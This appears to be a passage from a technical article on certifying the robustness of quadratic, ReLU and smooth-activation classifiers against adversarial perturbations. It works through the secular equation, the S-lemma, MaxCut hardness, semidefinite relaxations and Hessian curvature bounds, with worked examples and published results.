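In the eigenvector basis the problem separates. Write $x=\sum_i a_iq_i$ as before. Condition 1 then gives the $i$-th component of the perturbation as $-\lambda_ia_i/(\lambda_i+\mu)$, and if the minimizer lies on the sphere, $\mu$ must solve

$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i^2a_i^2}{(\lambda_i+\mu)^2}=r^2.$$

This is the secular equation. Conditions 2 and 3 require $\mu$ to be at least $m=\max(0,-\lambda_{\min})$. For $\mu > m$ the left-hand side falls steadily towards zero, so there is at most one root. *Trust Region Subproblem with a Fixed Number of Additional Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) shows that the left-hand side is also strictly convex, which helps Newton's method. *An active-set algorithm for norm constrained quadratic problems* (2019) explains that the correct $\mu$ is the rightmost eigenvalue of a certain larger matrix, so it can be found without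 a root search.

In the running example, with $Q=\mathrm{diag}(3,-1)$ and $x=(1,1)$, the closed formula certified a radius of 0.302. At that radius, the root is $\mu\approx8.20$ and the lowest margin in the ball is 0.31, while the closed formula gives a lower bound of zero.

To find the exact radius there is no need to try one $r$ after another. The perturbed input $x+\delta$ has components $\mu a_i/(\lambda_i+\mu)$, so for a layer without biases the margin reaches zero when

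$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_ia_i^2}{(\lambda_i+\mu)^2}=0.$$

In the example this reads $3/(3+\mu)^2=1/(\mu-1)^2$, and the solution is $\mu=3+2\sqrt3=6.464$. The perturbation is

$$\delta=\left(-\tfrac{3}{9.464},\ \tfrac{1}{5.464}\right)=(-0.317,\ 0.183),$$

with length 0.366, the same distance that we found by geometry.

The equation has a second root, $\mu=-0.464$, which violates conditions 2 and 3. It gives the closest point on the other boundary line, $x_2=-\sqrt3\,x_1$, at distance 1.366. Alexandr and colleagues count such critical points, including complex ones, as a measure of how hard exact certification is. A quadratic boundary without biases has $2k-2$ of them, where $k$ is the number of distinct nonzero eigenvalues, and biases raise the count to at most $2k+1$. The count grows much faster for deeper polynomial networks. A general polynomial solver would have to find all the critical points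 and compare their distances, but for a quadratic, the eigenvalue condition identifies the closest one in advance.

### Why a single number is enough

All this follows from the S-lemma, which Yakubovich proved in 1971. Let $p$ and $h$ be quadratic functions, with $h$ negative somewhere. In Wang and Xia's statement, no point satisfies both $p<0$ and $h\le0$ if and only if some $\mu\ge0$ makes $p+\mu h$ non-negative everywhere. One direction is obvious, because such a $\mu$ gives $p\ge-\mu h\ge0$ wherever $h\le0$. The converse is surprising because it holds even when neither function is convex.

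For a certificate, let $p(\delta)=f(x+\delta)$ and $h(\delta)=\|\delta\|^2-r^2$, which is negative at $\delta=0$. If the margin never becomes negative in the ball, then a suitable $\mu$ exists, and it is a complete proof. There is no duality gap, meaning that the best bound of this kind equals the true minimum. Checking the proof takes one more eigenvalue computation, because $p+\mu h$ is non-negative everywhere exactly when the matrix

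$$\begin{pmatrix}Q+\mu I&Qx\\x^TQ&f(x)-\mu r^2\end{pmatrix}$$

has no negative eigenvalues.

For a given $\mu>m$, the largest radius that passes this test is

$$r(\mu)=\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{\lambda_ia_i^2}{\lambda_i+\mu}},$$

provided that the sum is positive. Every such $\mu$ gives a valid certified radius, and the best $\mu$ gives the true distance. In the example, $\mu=10$ gives 0.346, $\mu=6$ gives 0.365 and $\mu=6.464$ gives 0.366. An imprecise root search therefore costs a little radius but doesn't make the certificate false, as long as the eigenvalues themselves are right.

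### The hard case

The secular equation can fail to have a root, which is known in optimization as the hard case. This happens when $Qx$ has no component along the eigenvector for $\lambda_{\min}$ and $r$ is large. The left-hand side then lacks the term that would grow without limit as $\mu$ approaches $-\lambda_{\min}$, so it stays bounded and can't reach $r^2$.

If $Q$ stays $\mathrm{diag}(3,-1)$ but the input moves to $(1,0)$, the margin is 3 and $Qx=(3,0)$ is perpendicular to the lowest eigenvector, $(0,1)$. Condition 1 gives $\delta=(-3/(3+\mu),\,0)$, whose length is at most 0.75 for $\mu\ge1$. For balls of radius less than 0.75, an ordinary root still exists. *Implicit regularity and linear convergence rates for the generalized trust-region subproblem* (2021) has a similar $2\times2$ example, in which the gradient is perpendicular to the lowest eigenvector and an ordinary root exists.

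For larger balls, $\mu$ is fixed at 1. The matrix $Q+\mu I$ then maps $(0,1)$ to zero, so adding any multiple of that vector to $\delta$ preserves condition 1. *Hölderian error bounds and Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequality for the trust region subproblem* (2019) gives the general form, a pseudoinverse solution plus a vector from the lowest eigenspace, scaled so that the sum reaches the sphere. Here the nearest boundary points are $\delta=(-0.75,\pm0.433)$, so the true distance is 0.866 and two perturbations attain it.

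A program that does not handle the hard case can issue a false certificate. If it searches for a root below $\mu=1$, it finds $\mu=0$ and the perturbation $(-1,0)$, and reports a radius of 1. Maximizing $r(\mu)$ over the allowed values avoids this error without handling the hard case separately. In this example $r(\mu)^2=3/(3+\mu)$, which is largest at the limit $\mu=1$ and gives a radius of $\sqrt{0.75}\approx 0.866$.

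*Linear Constrained Rayleigh Quotient Optimization* (2019) notes that the hard case isn't really hard to compute, and that the easy case is generic, so random inputs practically never fall into the hard case. Structured inputs can. The earlier bias example, $1-x_1^2$ at the origin, does because its gradient is zero there. Inputs that almost fall into the hard case may be more common. If the lowest eigenvector of a margin function lies mostly on edge pixels that are almost always black, much like the overfitted eigenvectors of the digit classifiers, $Qx$ has almost no component along it.

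### Cost, and many classes

The 45 eigendecompositions of a ten-class problem can be reused for every input. For MNIST the matrices are $784\times784$, which is small for numerical linear algebra. Each new input then requires a change of basis and a scalar search for each rival class, and each step of the search computes a sum over the eigenvalues.

Alexandr and colleagues proved that each rival class can be checked separately, so the problem needs no extra inequalities to exclude points where two classes tie but a third scores higher. They present this mainly as a reduction in the number of equations, from $n+k-1$ to $n+1$ for $n$ inputs and $k$ classes, which for MNIST is only from 793 to 785. The benefit is larger for a quadratic layer, because the S-lemma allows only one constraint and could not handle the extra inequalities.

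The closed formula is still useful as a filter. One computes it for all rivals, finds the exact distance to the rival with the smallest closed-form radius, and skips every rival whose closed-form radius exceeds the smallest exact distance found so far.

Even storing $Q$ is a problem for large inputs. A colour image of $96\times96$ pixels has 27,648 entries, so $Q$ has 764 million. Iterative solvers such as *trlib* (2016) build a small tridiagonal matrix to approximate $Q$ and solve the trust-region problem with it. The perturbation they return is only an attack, and a certificate also needs a proof that $Q+\mu I$ has no negative eigenvalues.

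### A limit on each pixel

Many papers limit the change to each pixel instead of the perturbation's total length, so that $|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$ for every $i$. For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation then moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. The exact radius still has a simple formula, the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

Bounding each pixel's perturbation separately makes the problem NP-hard for a quadratic layer. The Euclidean case was easy because a ball is unchanged by rotation, so one can rotate to the eigenvectors and treat each component separately. A box of allowed perturbations is aligned with the pixels, and rotating it generally produces constraints that mix the components. In the S-lemma formulation, the box gives one quadratic constraint per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST image. Polyak's version of the lemma for two constraints,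 quoted by Wang and Xia, already needs extra conditions.

The worst case over a box is easy to compute only if the eigenvectors line up with the pixels, as in the running example. There the worst perturbation of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel is $(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$, and solving $3(1-\varepsilon)^2=(1+\varepsilon)^2$ gives an exact per-pixel radius of 0.268. The Euclidean radius also gives a certificate, because a box with half-width $r/\sqrt d$ fits inside a ball of radius $r$. In the example, this certifies a per-pixel radius of $0.366/\sqrt2=0.259$. The conversion loses little with two pixels, but with 784 it divides the Euclidean radius by 28.

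The hardness comes from a problem about graphs called MaxCut: divide the vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. A bilinear layer can encode any graph. Use one input per vertex, give each edge a hidden unit $(x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)$, and let the margin function be

$$f(x)=K-\tfrac14\sum_{\text{edges}}(x_i-x_j)^2.$$

At the input $x=0$ with $\varepsilon=1$, the sum is largest at a corner of the box, where each input is $1$ or $-1$. The signs divide the vertices into two groups, and each edge between the groups lowers the margin by 1. The margin therefore stays positive throughout the box if and only if every division cuts fewer than $K$ edges, so an efficient exact certifier for all bilinear layers would also solve MaxCut efficiently.

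*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) proves hardness from a closely related problem and gives an efficient approximation algorithm. For a quadratic classifier with $n$ inputs, the algorithm either proves that no perturbation within $\varepsilon$ changes the class or finds one that does within $C\varepsilon\sqrt{\log n}$, for some constant $C$. It replaces each unknown $\delta_i$ with a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$, and each product $\delta_i\delta_j$ with a dot product. This gives a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose constraint is that a matrix has no negative eigenvalues. If the margin cannot be made negative even in this more permissive problem, no perturbation within $\varepsilon$ changes the class. Otherwise the algorithm turns the vectors back into numbers by random projection, which on average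 keeps the value of the objective but may exceed the per-pixel limit by the factor $\sqrt{\log n}$. A better factor seems unlikely, because it would improve on the best known approximation for a well-studied combinatorial problem.

The problem is NP-hard in the worst case, but small trained networks can be manageable. Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, solve the per-pixel problem exactly by branch and bound. They add a term $\alpha\sum_i(\delta_i^2-\varepsilon^2)$ to the margin function. With $\alpha\ge m$ the sum is convex and never above the margin inside the box, so its minimum is a valid lower bound, too low by at most $\alpha d\varepsilon^2$. If this bound doesn't settle the question, they halve the range of one pixel and treat the two smaller boxes separately. They tested networks with one quadratic layer of 16 hidden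 units on 1,000 images per dataset, and compared their method with the commercial solver Gurobi.

| Dataset and per-pixel limit | Correctly classified | Proved robust | Attack found | Undecided | Time (s) | Gurobi (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.013 | 961 | 890 | 71 | 0 | 1.8 | 15.1 |
| MNIST, 0.05 | 961 | 267 | 682 | 12 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 460 | 277 | 183 | 0 | 1.0 | 250 |
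| STL-10, 1/255 | 362 | 113 | 246 | 3 | 3.6 | out of memory |

CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain small colour photographs. The undecided images exceeded the limit of 60 seconds per problem. Almost every image got a definite answer, so the counts of robust images are low because the networks are fragile, not because the bound is loose.

### An eigenvalue bound for the box

When an exact answer is too expensive, eigenvalues still give an upper bound on a quadratic form over a box. Suppose every entry of $y$ lies between $-1$ and 1, and $y$ has $D$ entries. Then $\|y\|^2\le D$, so $y^TMy$ is at most $D$ times the largest eigenvalue of $M$, if that is positive. This replaces the box by the ball around it. One can do better by moving part of the diagonal out of the matrix first. For any numbers $c_1,\dots,c_D$,

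$$y^TMy=y^T(M-\mathrm{diag}(c))\,y+\sum_ic_iy_i^2\ \le\ D\,\lambda^+_{\max}(M-\mathrm{diag}(c))+\sum_i\max(c_i,0),$$

where $\lambda^+_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all are negative.

A path of three vertices joined by two edges shows the effect. Its largest cut contains both edges. In the MaxCut construction the sum over edges is $x^TLx$, with

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

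whose eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3. The plain bound is $\tfrac14\times3\times3=2.25$ edges. With $c=(2,4,2)$ the largest eigenvalue of $L-\mathrm{diag}(c)$ is zero, and the bound becomes $\tfrac14\times8=2$, which is exact. The correction doesn't always close the gap. For a triangle, the symmetry of the graph makes equal corrections optimal and the bound stays at 2.25, although no division cuts more than two edges.

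Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, used this bound to certify networks with one hidden layer and an ordinary activation such as ReLU. The margin function $f(x)=v^T\sigma(Wx)$ is not quadratic, but the bound on its slope is:

1. Changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ changes $f$ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest value of $\|\nabla f\|_1$, the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient.
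2. The gradient is $W^T\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s$, where $s$ lists the slopes of the hidden units' activations. For ReLU each slope is between 0 and 1. The bound lets $s$ take any such values, whether or not an actual input produces them.
3. The sum of absolute values equals the maximum of $t^TW^T\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s$ over all $t$ with entries between $-1$ and 1.
4. After rescaling the slopes to the same range, this is $\tfrac14y^TMy$, where $y$ contains the constant 1, the entries of $t$ and the rescaled slopes, and the symmetric matrix $M$ contains products of weights.

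The eigenvalue bound then gives, for every allowed $\delta$,

$$f(x+\delta)\ \ge\ f(x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\Big[D\,\lambda^+_{\max}(M-\mathrm{diag}(c))+\sum_i\max(c_i,0)\Big].$$

Anyone implementing this should derive $M$ from step 3, because the matrix printed in the paper couples the constant 1 to the slopes instead of to $t$. This is presumably a slip, and it can make the bound too small. For one hidden unit with input weights $(1,-1)$ and output weight 1, the true maximum is 2, but the printed matrix gives 1.

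Because the bracket depends only on the weights, a quarter of it is a global Lipschitz constant of $f$ for per-pixel changes, and one computation per pair of classes works for all inputs. The bound is loose for most networks because it also covers slopes far from any real image.

### Training against the bound

Finding the best $c$ means solving a semidefinite program, which took about 10 minutes per pair of classes, too long to repeat at every training step. But every $c$ gives a valid bound, so Raghunathan and colleagues treated $c$ as extra parameters and used gradient descent on both $c$ and the weights to lower the bracketed expression. Each step needs only the top eigenvector of a matrix, which standard iterative methods find quickly. The $c$ reached at the end of training gives a certificate almost as good as the one from solving the program fully.

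They argue that an upper bound on the worst case is also a safer training target than an attack. Adversarial training, which trains on the perturbations an attack finds, minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The optimizer can reduce that bound just by moving to weights where the attack works badly. A loose upper bound raises the training loss, so the optimizer tends to avoid weights where the bound is loose.

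The resulting MNIST network had 500 hidden units and an ordinary test error of 4.2%. Its certified error at $\varepsilon=0.1$ was 35%, meaning that no attack within that limit could make it misclassify more than 35% of the test images. The strongest attack tried produced an error of 16%. This was one of the first two methods to produce a trained network with a meaningful certificate, and its figures are now of historical interest. The other method, by Kolter and Wong, used linear programs and achieved a certified error of 26% on a network of the same size. Each method's bound was nearly useless on the other's network, giving certified errors of 93% and 99%, so the certificates depended heavily on training the network for the bound being used.

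Later that year, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, removed much of that dependence. They described each ReLU exactly instead of bounding its slope. Its output $z$ for an input $u$ is the only number that satisfies $z\ge0$, $z\ge u$ and $z(z-u)=0$. These constraints are linear or quadratic, so the constraints for every unit in every layer can be relaxed together to a single semidefinite program. The program works for any depth. Its matrix contains the products of all pairs of units, so it constrains the units jointly and captures interactions that a linear program misses when it treats each unit separately.

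For the network with a certified error of 35%, the new program lowered it to 20% without retraining. It also certified an error of at most 18% for a four-layer network trained only adversarially, for which the linear program certified nothing. The gain depends on adding upper and lower limits for the hidden units, since without them the certified error was above 90%. The new program also needs much more computation per image. Its constraints depend on the input, so a single computation no longer covers the whole test set, and each image took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor.

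## Smooth activations: bounding the eigenvalues of the Hessian

A quadratic margin function has the same curvature everywhere, so one eigendecomposition describes it completely. The curvature of a network with smooth activations, such as sigmoid, tanh or softplus (a rounded version of ReLU), varies with the input, but a bound on the worst curvature is enough for a certificate. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) shows how to compute such a bound from the weights and how to use it.

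### From a constant Hessian to a bounded one

The Hessian $H(x)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the margin function $f$ at $x$, and its eigenvalues measure how fast the slope changes. Suppose that at every input these eigenvalues all lie between two numbers $m$ and $M$. Usually $m$ is negative and $M$ positive. By Taylor's theorem,

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^TH(\xi)\,\delta$$

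for some point $\xi$ on the line from $x$ to $x+\delta$. We don't know where $\xi$ is, but the Rayleigh quotient guarantees that the last term is at least $\tfrac m2\|\delta\|^2$ wherever it lies. The argument for one quadratic layer then goes through as before. With $\kappa=\max(0,-m)$, it gives the certified radius

$$r=\frac{2f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|+\sqrt{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2+2\kappa f(x)}}.$$

A purely quadratic network is the special case of a constant Hessian. For $f(x)=x^TQx$ the gradient is $2Qx$ and the Hessian is $2Q$ at every input, so $\kappa$ is twice the size of the most negative eigenvalue of $Q$, and the formula turns into the earlier one. (The earlier $m$ was that size itself. From here on, $m$ is a signed bound on the Hessian's eigenvalues.)

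As an example, take a network with two softplus units and the margin function

$$f(x)=2s(x_1)-s(2x_2),\qquad s(t)=\log(1+e^t).$$

The second derivative of softplus lies between 0 and 0.25, so the Hessian's eigenvalues lie between $m=-1$ and $M=0.5$. At the origin, the margin is $\log 2=0.693$ and the gradient is $(1,-1)$, so the formula certifies a radius of 0.426.

### The nearest boundary point as a convex problem

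As with one quadratic layer, the closed formula is usually too cautious, so Singla and Feizi look for the nearest boundary point directly. For a number $\eta$, called the multiplier, define

$$d(\eta)=\min_\delta\Big[\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2+\eta f(x+\delta)\Big].$$

The second term is zero at every boundary point, so $d(\eta)$ is at most half the squared distance to the nearest boundary point. Hence $\sqrt{2d(\eta)}$ is a certified radius whenever $d(\eta)$ is positive. Maximizing $d(\eta)$ over the multiplier $\eta$ gives the largest such radius, and this maximization is the dual of the nearest-boundary problem.

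This works only if the minimum is global. A descent method that got stuck in a local minimum would return too large a value, and the certificate would be false. Theorem 1 of the paper rules this out for a range of multipliers. The Hessian of the expression in brackets is $I+\eta H$, and its eigenvalues are $1+\eta\lambda$ with $\lambda$ between $m$ and $M$. None of them is negative if

$$-\frac1M\le\eta\le-\frac1m,$$

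so the problem is convex there and gradient descent finds the global minimum. *Fantastic Four* (2019), a paper on the singular values of convolution layers, restates the condition with strict inequalities, which also make the minimizer unique. Where $f(x)$ is positive, negative multipliers are useless, because $\delta=0$ already makes the expression negative. Only the upper limit $-1/m$ then matters.

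Singla and Feizi search for the best multiplier by bisection, raising $\eta$ if the margin at the minimizer is positive and lowering it otherwise. If the search ends at a minimizer where the margin is zero, the certificate is exact. That minimizer is a boundary point, so the true distance is at most its distance from $x$, and $d(\eta)$ implies that the true distance is at least that.

This check is equivalent to a condition on the slope. At the nearest boundary point, the perturbation $\delta$ points directly against the gradient, and the multiplier is $\eta=\|\delta\|/\|\nabla f\|$. It is within the limit if the slope $\|\nabla f\|$ is at least $|m|$ times the distance $\|\delta\|$. Exact answers are therefore most likely when the boundary is close, the margin function is steep there, and the curvature bound is small.

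In the softplus example the search ends at $\eta=0.283$, well below the limit of 1. It finds the boundary point $(-0.248,\,0.387)$ at a distance of 0.460.

| Calculation at the origin | Radius | Is it a certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Margin divided by the global Lipschitz constant, 2.83 | 0.245 | Yes |
| Closed curvature formula | 0.426 | Yes |
| Search over multipliers | 0.460 | Yes, and exact |
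| Margin divided by gradient length | 0.490 | No, larger than the true distance |

For a quadratic layer, $\eta$ equals $1/(2\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the multiplier of the trust-region problem, and the limit $\eta\le-1/m$ is the condition that $Q+\mu I$ has no negative eigenvalues. The hard case of the trust-region problem also occurs here. With $Q=\mathrm{diag}(3,-1)$ and $x=(1,0)$, the search stops at the limit $\eta=1/2$ with $\delta=(-0.75,0)$, where the margin is still 0.19. Singla and Feizi use the length of $\delta$, here 0.75, as the certified radius, but $\sqrt{2d(\eta)}$ gives the true distance, 0.866. Whenever the search stops at the limit with a positive margin, $\sqrt{2d(\eta)}$ is a larger and equally valid radius.

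Stopping the minimization early makes the computed $d(\eta)$ too high, and Singla and Feizi allow only 20 descent steps per multiplier. Convexity allows a correction when $0\le\eta<-1/m$. If $v$ is the gradient of the bracketed expression at the last step, subtracting $\|v\|^2/(2(1+\eta m))$ from the expression's value there gives a valid lower bound on the minimum.

To find the worst perturbation inside a ball of radius $\rho$, one similarly minimizes $f(x+\delta)+\tfrac\eta2(\|\delta\|^2-\rho^2)$, which is convex in $\delta$ for $\eta\ge-m$. The result is exact if the minimizer lies on the sphere $\|\delta\|=\rho$.

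### Computing the limits from the weights

Singla and Feizi count weight matrices, so their two-layer network has one hidden layer. Let $w_i$ be the input weights of hidden unit $i$, $z_i$ its input after adding the bias, and $u_i$ its weight in the margin function (the predicted class's output weight minus the rival's). The Hessian is

$$H(x)=\sum_i u_i\,\sigma''(z_i)\,w_iw_i^T.$$

The Hessian looks like the interaction matrix of a bilinear layer, except that the weight on each $w_iw_i^T$ varies with the input. This weight is bounded because the second derivative of the activation is bounded.

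| Activation | Largest slope $g$ | Range of the second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 1 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | −0.096 to 0.096 |
| Tanh | 1 | −0.770 to 0.770 |

Replacing each $\sigma''(z_i)$ with the lower end of its range if $u_i$ is positive, and the upper end if it is negative, gives a matrix $N$ that bounds the Hessian from below. This choice makes each $u_i\sigma''(z_i)$ as small as possible, so $H(x)-N$ is a sum of matrices $w_iw_i^T$ with non-negative weights and has no negative eigenvalues. The smallest eigenvalue of $N$ can therefore serve as $m$. Choosing the opposite ends gives a matrix $P$, whose largest eigenvalue can serve as $M$. Neither matrix depends on the input, so one computation per pair of classes covers the whole test set.

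With softplus, only units with a negative $u_i$ contribute to $N$, because units that raise the margin as they become more active can only curve it upwards.

ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so the method does not apply to it directly. For networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi instead bound each ReLU between two quadratic functions over the range its input can take inside a ball. The margin function then has a quadratic lower bound, to which the S-lemma applies. On an MNIST network with ordinary training, the mean certified radius was 0.59, compared with 0.50 for CROWN, which bounds each activation by linear functions.

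### Why the bound gets worse with depth

For a network with $L$ weight matrices, Singla and Feizi derive an exact formula for the Hessian, with one term per hidden layer:

$$H(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}B_\ell^T\,\mathrm{diag}\big(s_\ell\odot\sigma''(z_\ell)\big)\,B_\ell.$$

Here $z_\ell$ is the vector of inputs to the activations of layer $\ell$, $B_\ell$ is its Jacobian with respect to the network's input, and $s_\ell$ is the gradient of the margin function with respect to the layer's outputs. The curvature of the layer's activations, given by $\sigma''$, affects the margin through $s_\ell$. $B_\ell$ appears twice because a second derivative involves two small changes of the input, and both pass through the earlier layers.

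With one hidden layer, only $\sigma''$ depended on the input. Now $B_\ell$ and $s_\ell$ do as well, and the bound replaces each by its largest possible size:

$$\|H(x)\|\le h\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\beta_\ell^2\,\max_j S_{\ell,j}.$$

Here $h$ is the largest absolute value of $\sigma''$, and $\beta_\ell$ bounds the spectral norm of $B_\ell$, with $\beta_1=\|W_1\|$ and $\beta_\ell=g\|W_\ell\|\beta_{\ell-1}$. The vector $S_\ell$ bounds the absolute values of the entries of $s_\ell$. It is computed backwards from $S_{L-1}=|u|$ at the last hidden layer, using $S_\ell=g\,|W_{\ell+1}|^T S_{\ell+1}$, where the bars mean entry-by-entry absolute values. For deep networks, Singla and Feizi use the resulting number $K$ for both bounds, setting $m=-K$ and $M=K$.

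This curvature bound gets looser with depth because it squares $\beta_\ell$, a product of spectral norms that is already a loose Lipschitz bound for a deep stack of layers. For example, a new layer with $g\|W\|=5$ multiplies the Lipschitz bound by 5 but the last term of the curvature bound by 25.

Taking absolute values in $S_\ell$ also prevents contributions of opposite sign from cancelling. Suppose a unit affects the margin through 1,024 later units, and each path contributes $\pm0.0009$. The absolute values add up to 0.92, but with random signs the magnitude of the actual effect would typically be about 0.03.

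The bound also combines worst cases that cannot occur together. The term for the first layer uses the maximum second derivative of that layer's units, while the terms for later layers use the maximum slope of the same units. A sigmoid is steepest at zero, where its second derivative is zero.

Singla and Feizi compared $K$ with the largest Hessian eigenvalues they found at MNIST test images. The networks in the table had sigmoid activations and were trained adversarially, some with a penalty of weight 0.01 on $K$ and some without.

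| Layers | At test images, no penalty | Proved bound, no penalty | At test images, with penalty | Proved bound, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 72 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 19 | 3,295 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 87 | 343,582 | 1.7 | 10.2 |

Without the penalty, the proved curvature bound for a four-layer network is about 4,000 times the curvature at the test images. The true maximum could lie anywhere between the two, but real curvature seems unlikely to account for most of the gap. With the penalty, the ratio falls to about 6.

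### The 2020 experiments

The usefulness of the certificate depends largely on the penalty. At a radius of 0.5 on MNIST, certified accuracy for sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per layer was as follows.

| Layers | Ordinary training | With curvature penalty | With penalty and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.17% | 83.53% | 95.59% |
| 3 | 0% | 88.33% | 94.99% |
| 4 | 0% | 89.61% | 93.41% |

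The penalty alone lowered ordinary accuracy by at most one percentage point. For the four-layer network, it raised the curvature method's mean certified radius from 0.0045 to 1.05. CROWN certified a mean radius of 0.195 without the penalty, over 40 times the curvature method's, but only 0.41 with it. Like the eigenvalue bound of Raghunathan and colleagues, the curvature certificate works well only on networks trained for it.

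The paper's main comparison uses a radius of 1.58, the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel of a 784-pixel image by about 0.056. Softplus networks with 2, 3 and 4 layers reached certified accuracies of 69.79%, 57.78% and 53.19%. Interval-based training, which propagates a range of possible values for each unit through the network, reached 44.96%, 44.74% and 44.66% with ReLU networks of the same size. The curvature-trained networks also had higher ordinary accuracy, between 95.6% and 98.7%, compared with roughly 88% to 90% for interval-based training. Deeper networks needed a stronger penalty. With the penalty weight that was enough for two layers, the four-layer network had a certified accuracy of only 6.25%.

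Unless stated otherwise, Singla and Feizi certify only against the class with the second-highest score. The nearest boundary may belong to another class, so checking all rivals could lower these figures but not raise them. The figures are probably not far off, because in their tests the runner-up gave the smallest mean radius (1.55, against 2.00 for a random rival and 2.41 for the lowest-scoring class, in a two-layer network). The paper describes adapting randomized smoothing, a method based on random noise, to the same two-class test. It mentions no such change for the interval methods, so the comparison may favor the curvature method.

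In sigmoid networks with 2, 3 and 4 layers trained with the penalty, the exactness check confirmed that the search had found the nearest boundary point for 44.17%, 22.59% and 19.53% of MNIST test images. Without the penalty, the shares were 2.24%, 0.12% and 0.01%. In the penalized networks, the search also found the provably worst perturbation in a ball of radius 0.5 for all images. This problem was easier because the slope only has to be at least $|m|$ times the ball's radius. For the nearest boundary point, it has to be at least $|m|$ times the distance to the boundary, which is mostly well above 0.5 in these networks.

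CIFAR-10 was much harder for these fully connected networks. Ordinary accuracy was at most about 50%, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was between 18% and 27% with the penalty.

Singla and Feizi also tried limiting the curvature only near the input. For a two-layer network, this raised the mean radius from 0.50 to 0.58 with ordinary training but hardly helped with the penalty. For deeper networks, a simple version gave no significant gain. Their procedure computes curvature limits inside the previous certified radius and may then accept a larger radius, which those limits don't cover. A safe version first fixes a ball of radius $R$ and caps the certificate at $R$, as the local bound of Hein and Andriushchenko does.

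### Later work on curvature bounds

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) is the main follow-up. It replaces the search over multipliers with a closed formula. For the Euclidean norm, this is the formula above with a two-sided curvature limit in place of $\kappa$. It also covers other norms.

They also worked out when curvature beats a Lipschitz bound. If $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the margin function and $r_0=f(x)/L$ the radius it certifies, the curvature radius is at least as large whenever the curvature limit is at most

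$$\frac{2\,(L-\|\nabla f(x)\|)}{r_0}.$$

In the softplus example this threshold is 11.5 and the curvature limit is 1. Curvature helps most at inputs where the actual slope is far below $L$.

To bound the curvature, they split the network into parts. If $h=f_2\circ f_1$ applies $f_1$ and then $f_2$, the chain rule gives

$$C_h\le L_2\,C_1+C_2\,L_1^2,$$

where $L_i$ is a Lipschitz constant of $f_i$ and $C_i$ a Lipschitz constant of its derivative. The first term covers the change in the slope of $f_1$, and the second the change in the slope of $f_2$ as its input moves. The rule also handles residual layers, which add a linear map of their input to their output, and it accepts any valid Lipschitz bound for the parts, including much better ones than a product of spectral norms. However, $L_1$ still appears squared, so the growth with depth is slower but doesn't go away.

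Another improvement is possible because a certificate concerns only changes that start at $x$. Entesari and colleagues therefore define an anchored Lipschitz constant, which fixes one of the two compared points at $x$. For tanh, the global constant is 1, but the constant anchored at 2, which is the steepest slope of any line from that point on the curve to another, is below 0.582. In the composition rule, one factor $L_1$ becomes the spectral norm of the derivative of $f_1$ at $x$, and the other becomes an anchored constant.

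The same limits also give an upper bound on the true distance. After a step of length $t$ directly against the gradient, the margin is at most $f(x)-\|\nabla f(x)\|\,t+\tfrac C2t^2$, where $C$ is the curvature limit. If this expression reaches zero at some $t$, a successful perturbation of that length exists, and we know this without running an attack. In the softplus example, this happens at $t=0.63$. The closed formula gives a lower bound of 0.43, so the true distance is between 0.43 and 0.63.

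Their classification experiments still used MNIST and CIFAR-10. Curvature certificates seem to have remained limited to small networks, or to networks trained to have low curvature.

### Sensitivity at a single input

Many papers measure robustness by the network's sensitivity at the input, which takes less computation. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives of all class scores with respect to the input. A very small perturbation $\delta$ changes the scores by about $J\delta$, so the top singular vector of $J$ is the direction in which the scores change most, and the top singular value is the size of that change per unit of perturbation.

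The scores can change a lot without threatening the prediction. Suppose that in the softplus example $2s(x_1)$ is the score of the predicted class and $s(2x_2)$ is the score of the other class. At the origin $J$ is the identity matrix, so every direction is a top singular vector. But the margin falls fastest along $(-1,1)$, rises along $(1,-1)$, and does not change to first order along $(1,1)$.

The Fisher information matrix takes the predicted probabilities into account. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability of class $k$ after softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the output distribution moves:

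$$D(\delta)=\sum_kp_k(x)\,\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x+\delta)}.$$

Expand $\log p_k(x+\delta)$ to second order in $\delta$. The first-order terms add up to $-\sum_k\nabla p_k\cdot\delta$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. For the same reason the second derivatives of the $p_k$ cancel, and what remains is

$$D(\delta)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^TG\,\delta,\qquad G=\sum_kp_k\,(\nabla\log p_k)(\nabla\log p_k)^T.$$

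$G$ is the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input. Dividing $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top G\delta$ by $\|\delta\|^2$ gives half the Rayleigh quotient of $G$, so among perturbations of a given small length, one along the top eigenvector of $G$ changes the output distribution most.

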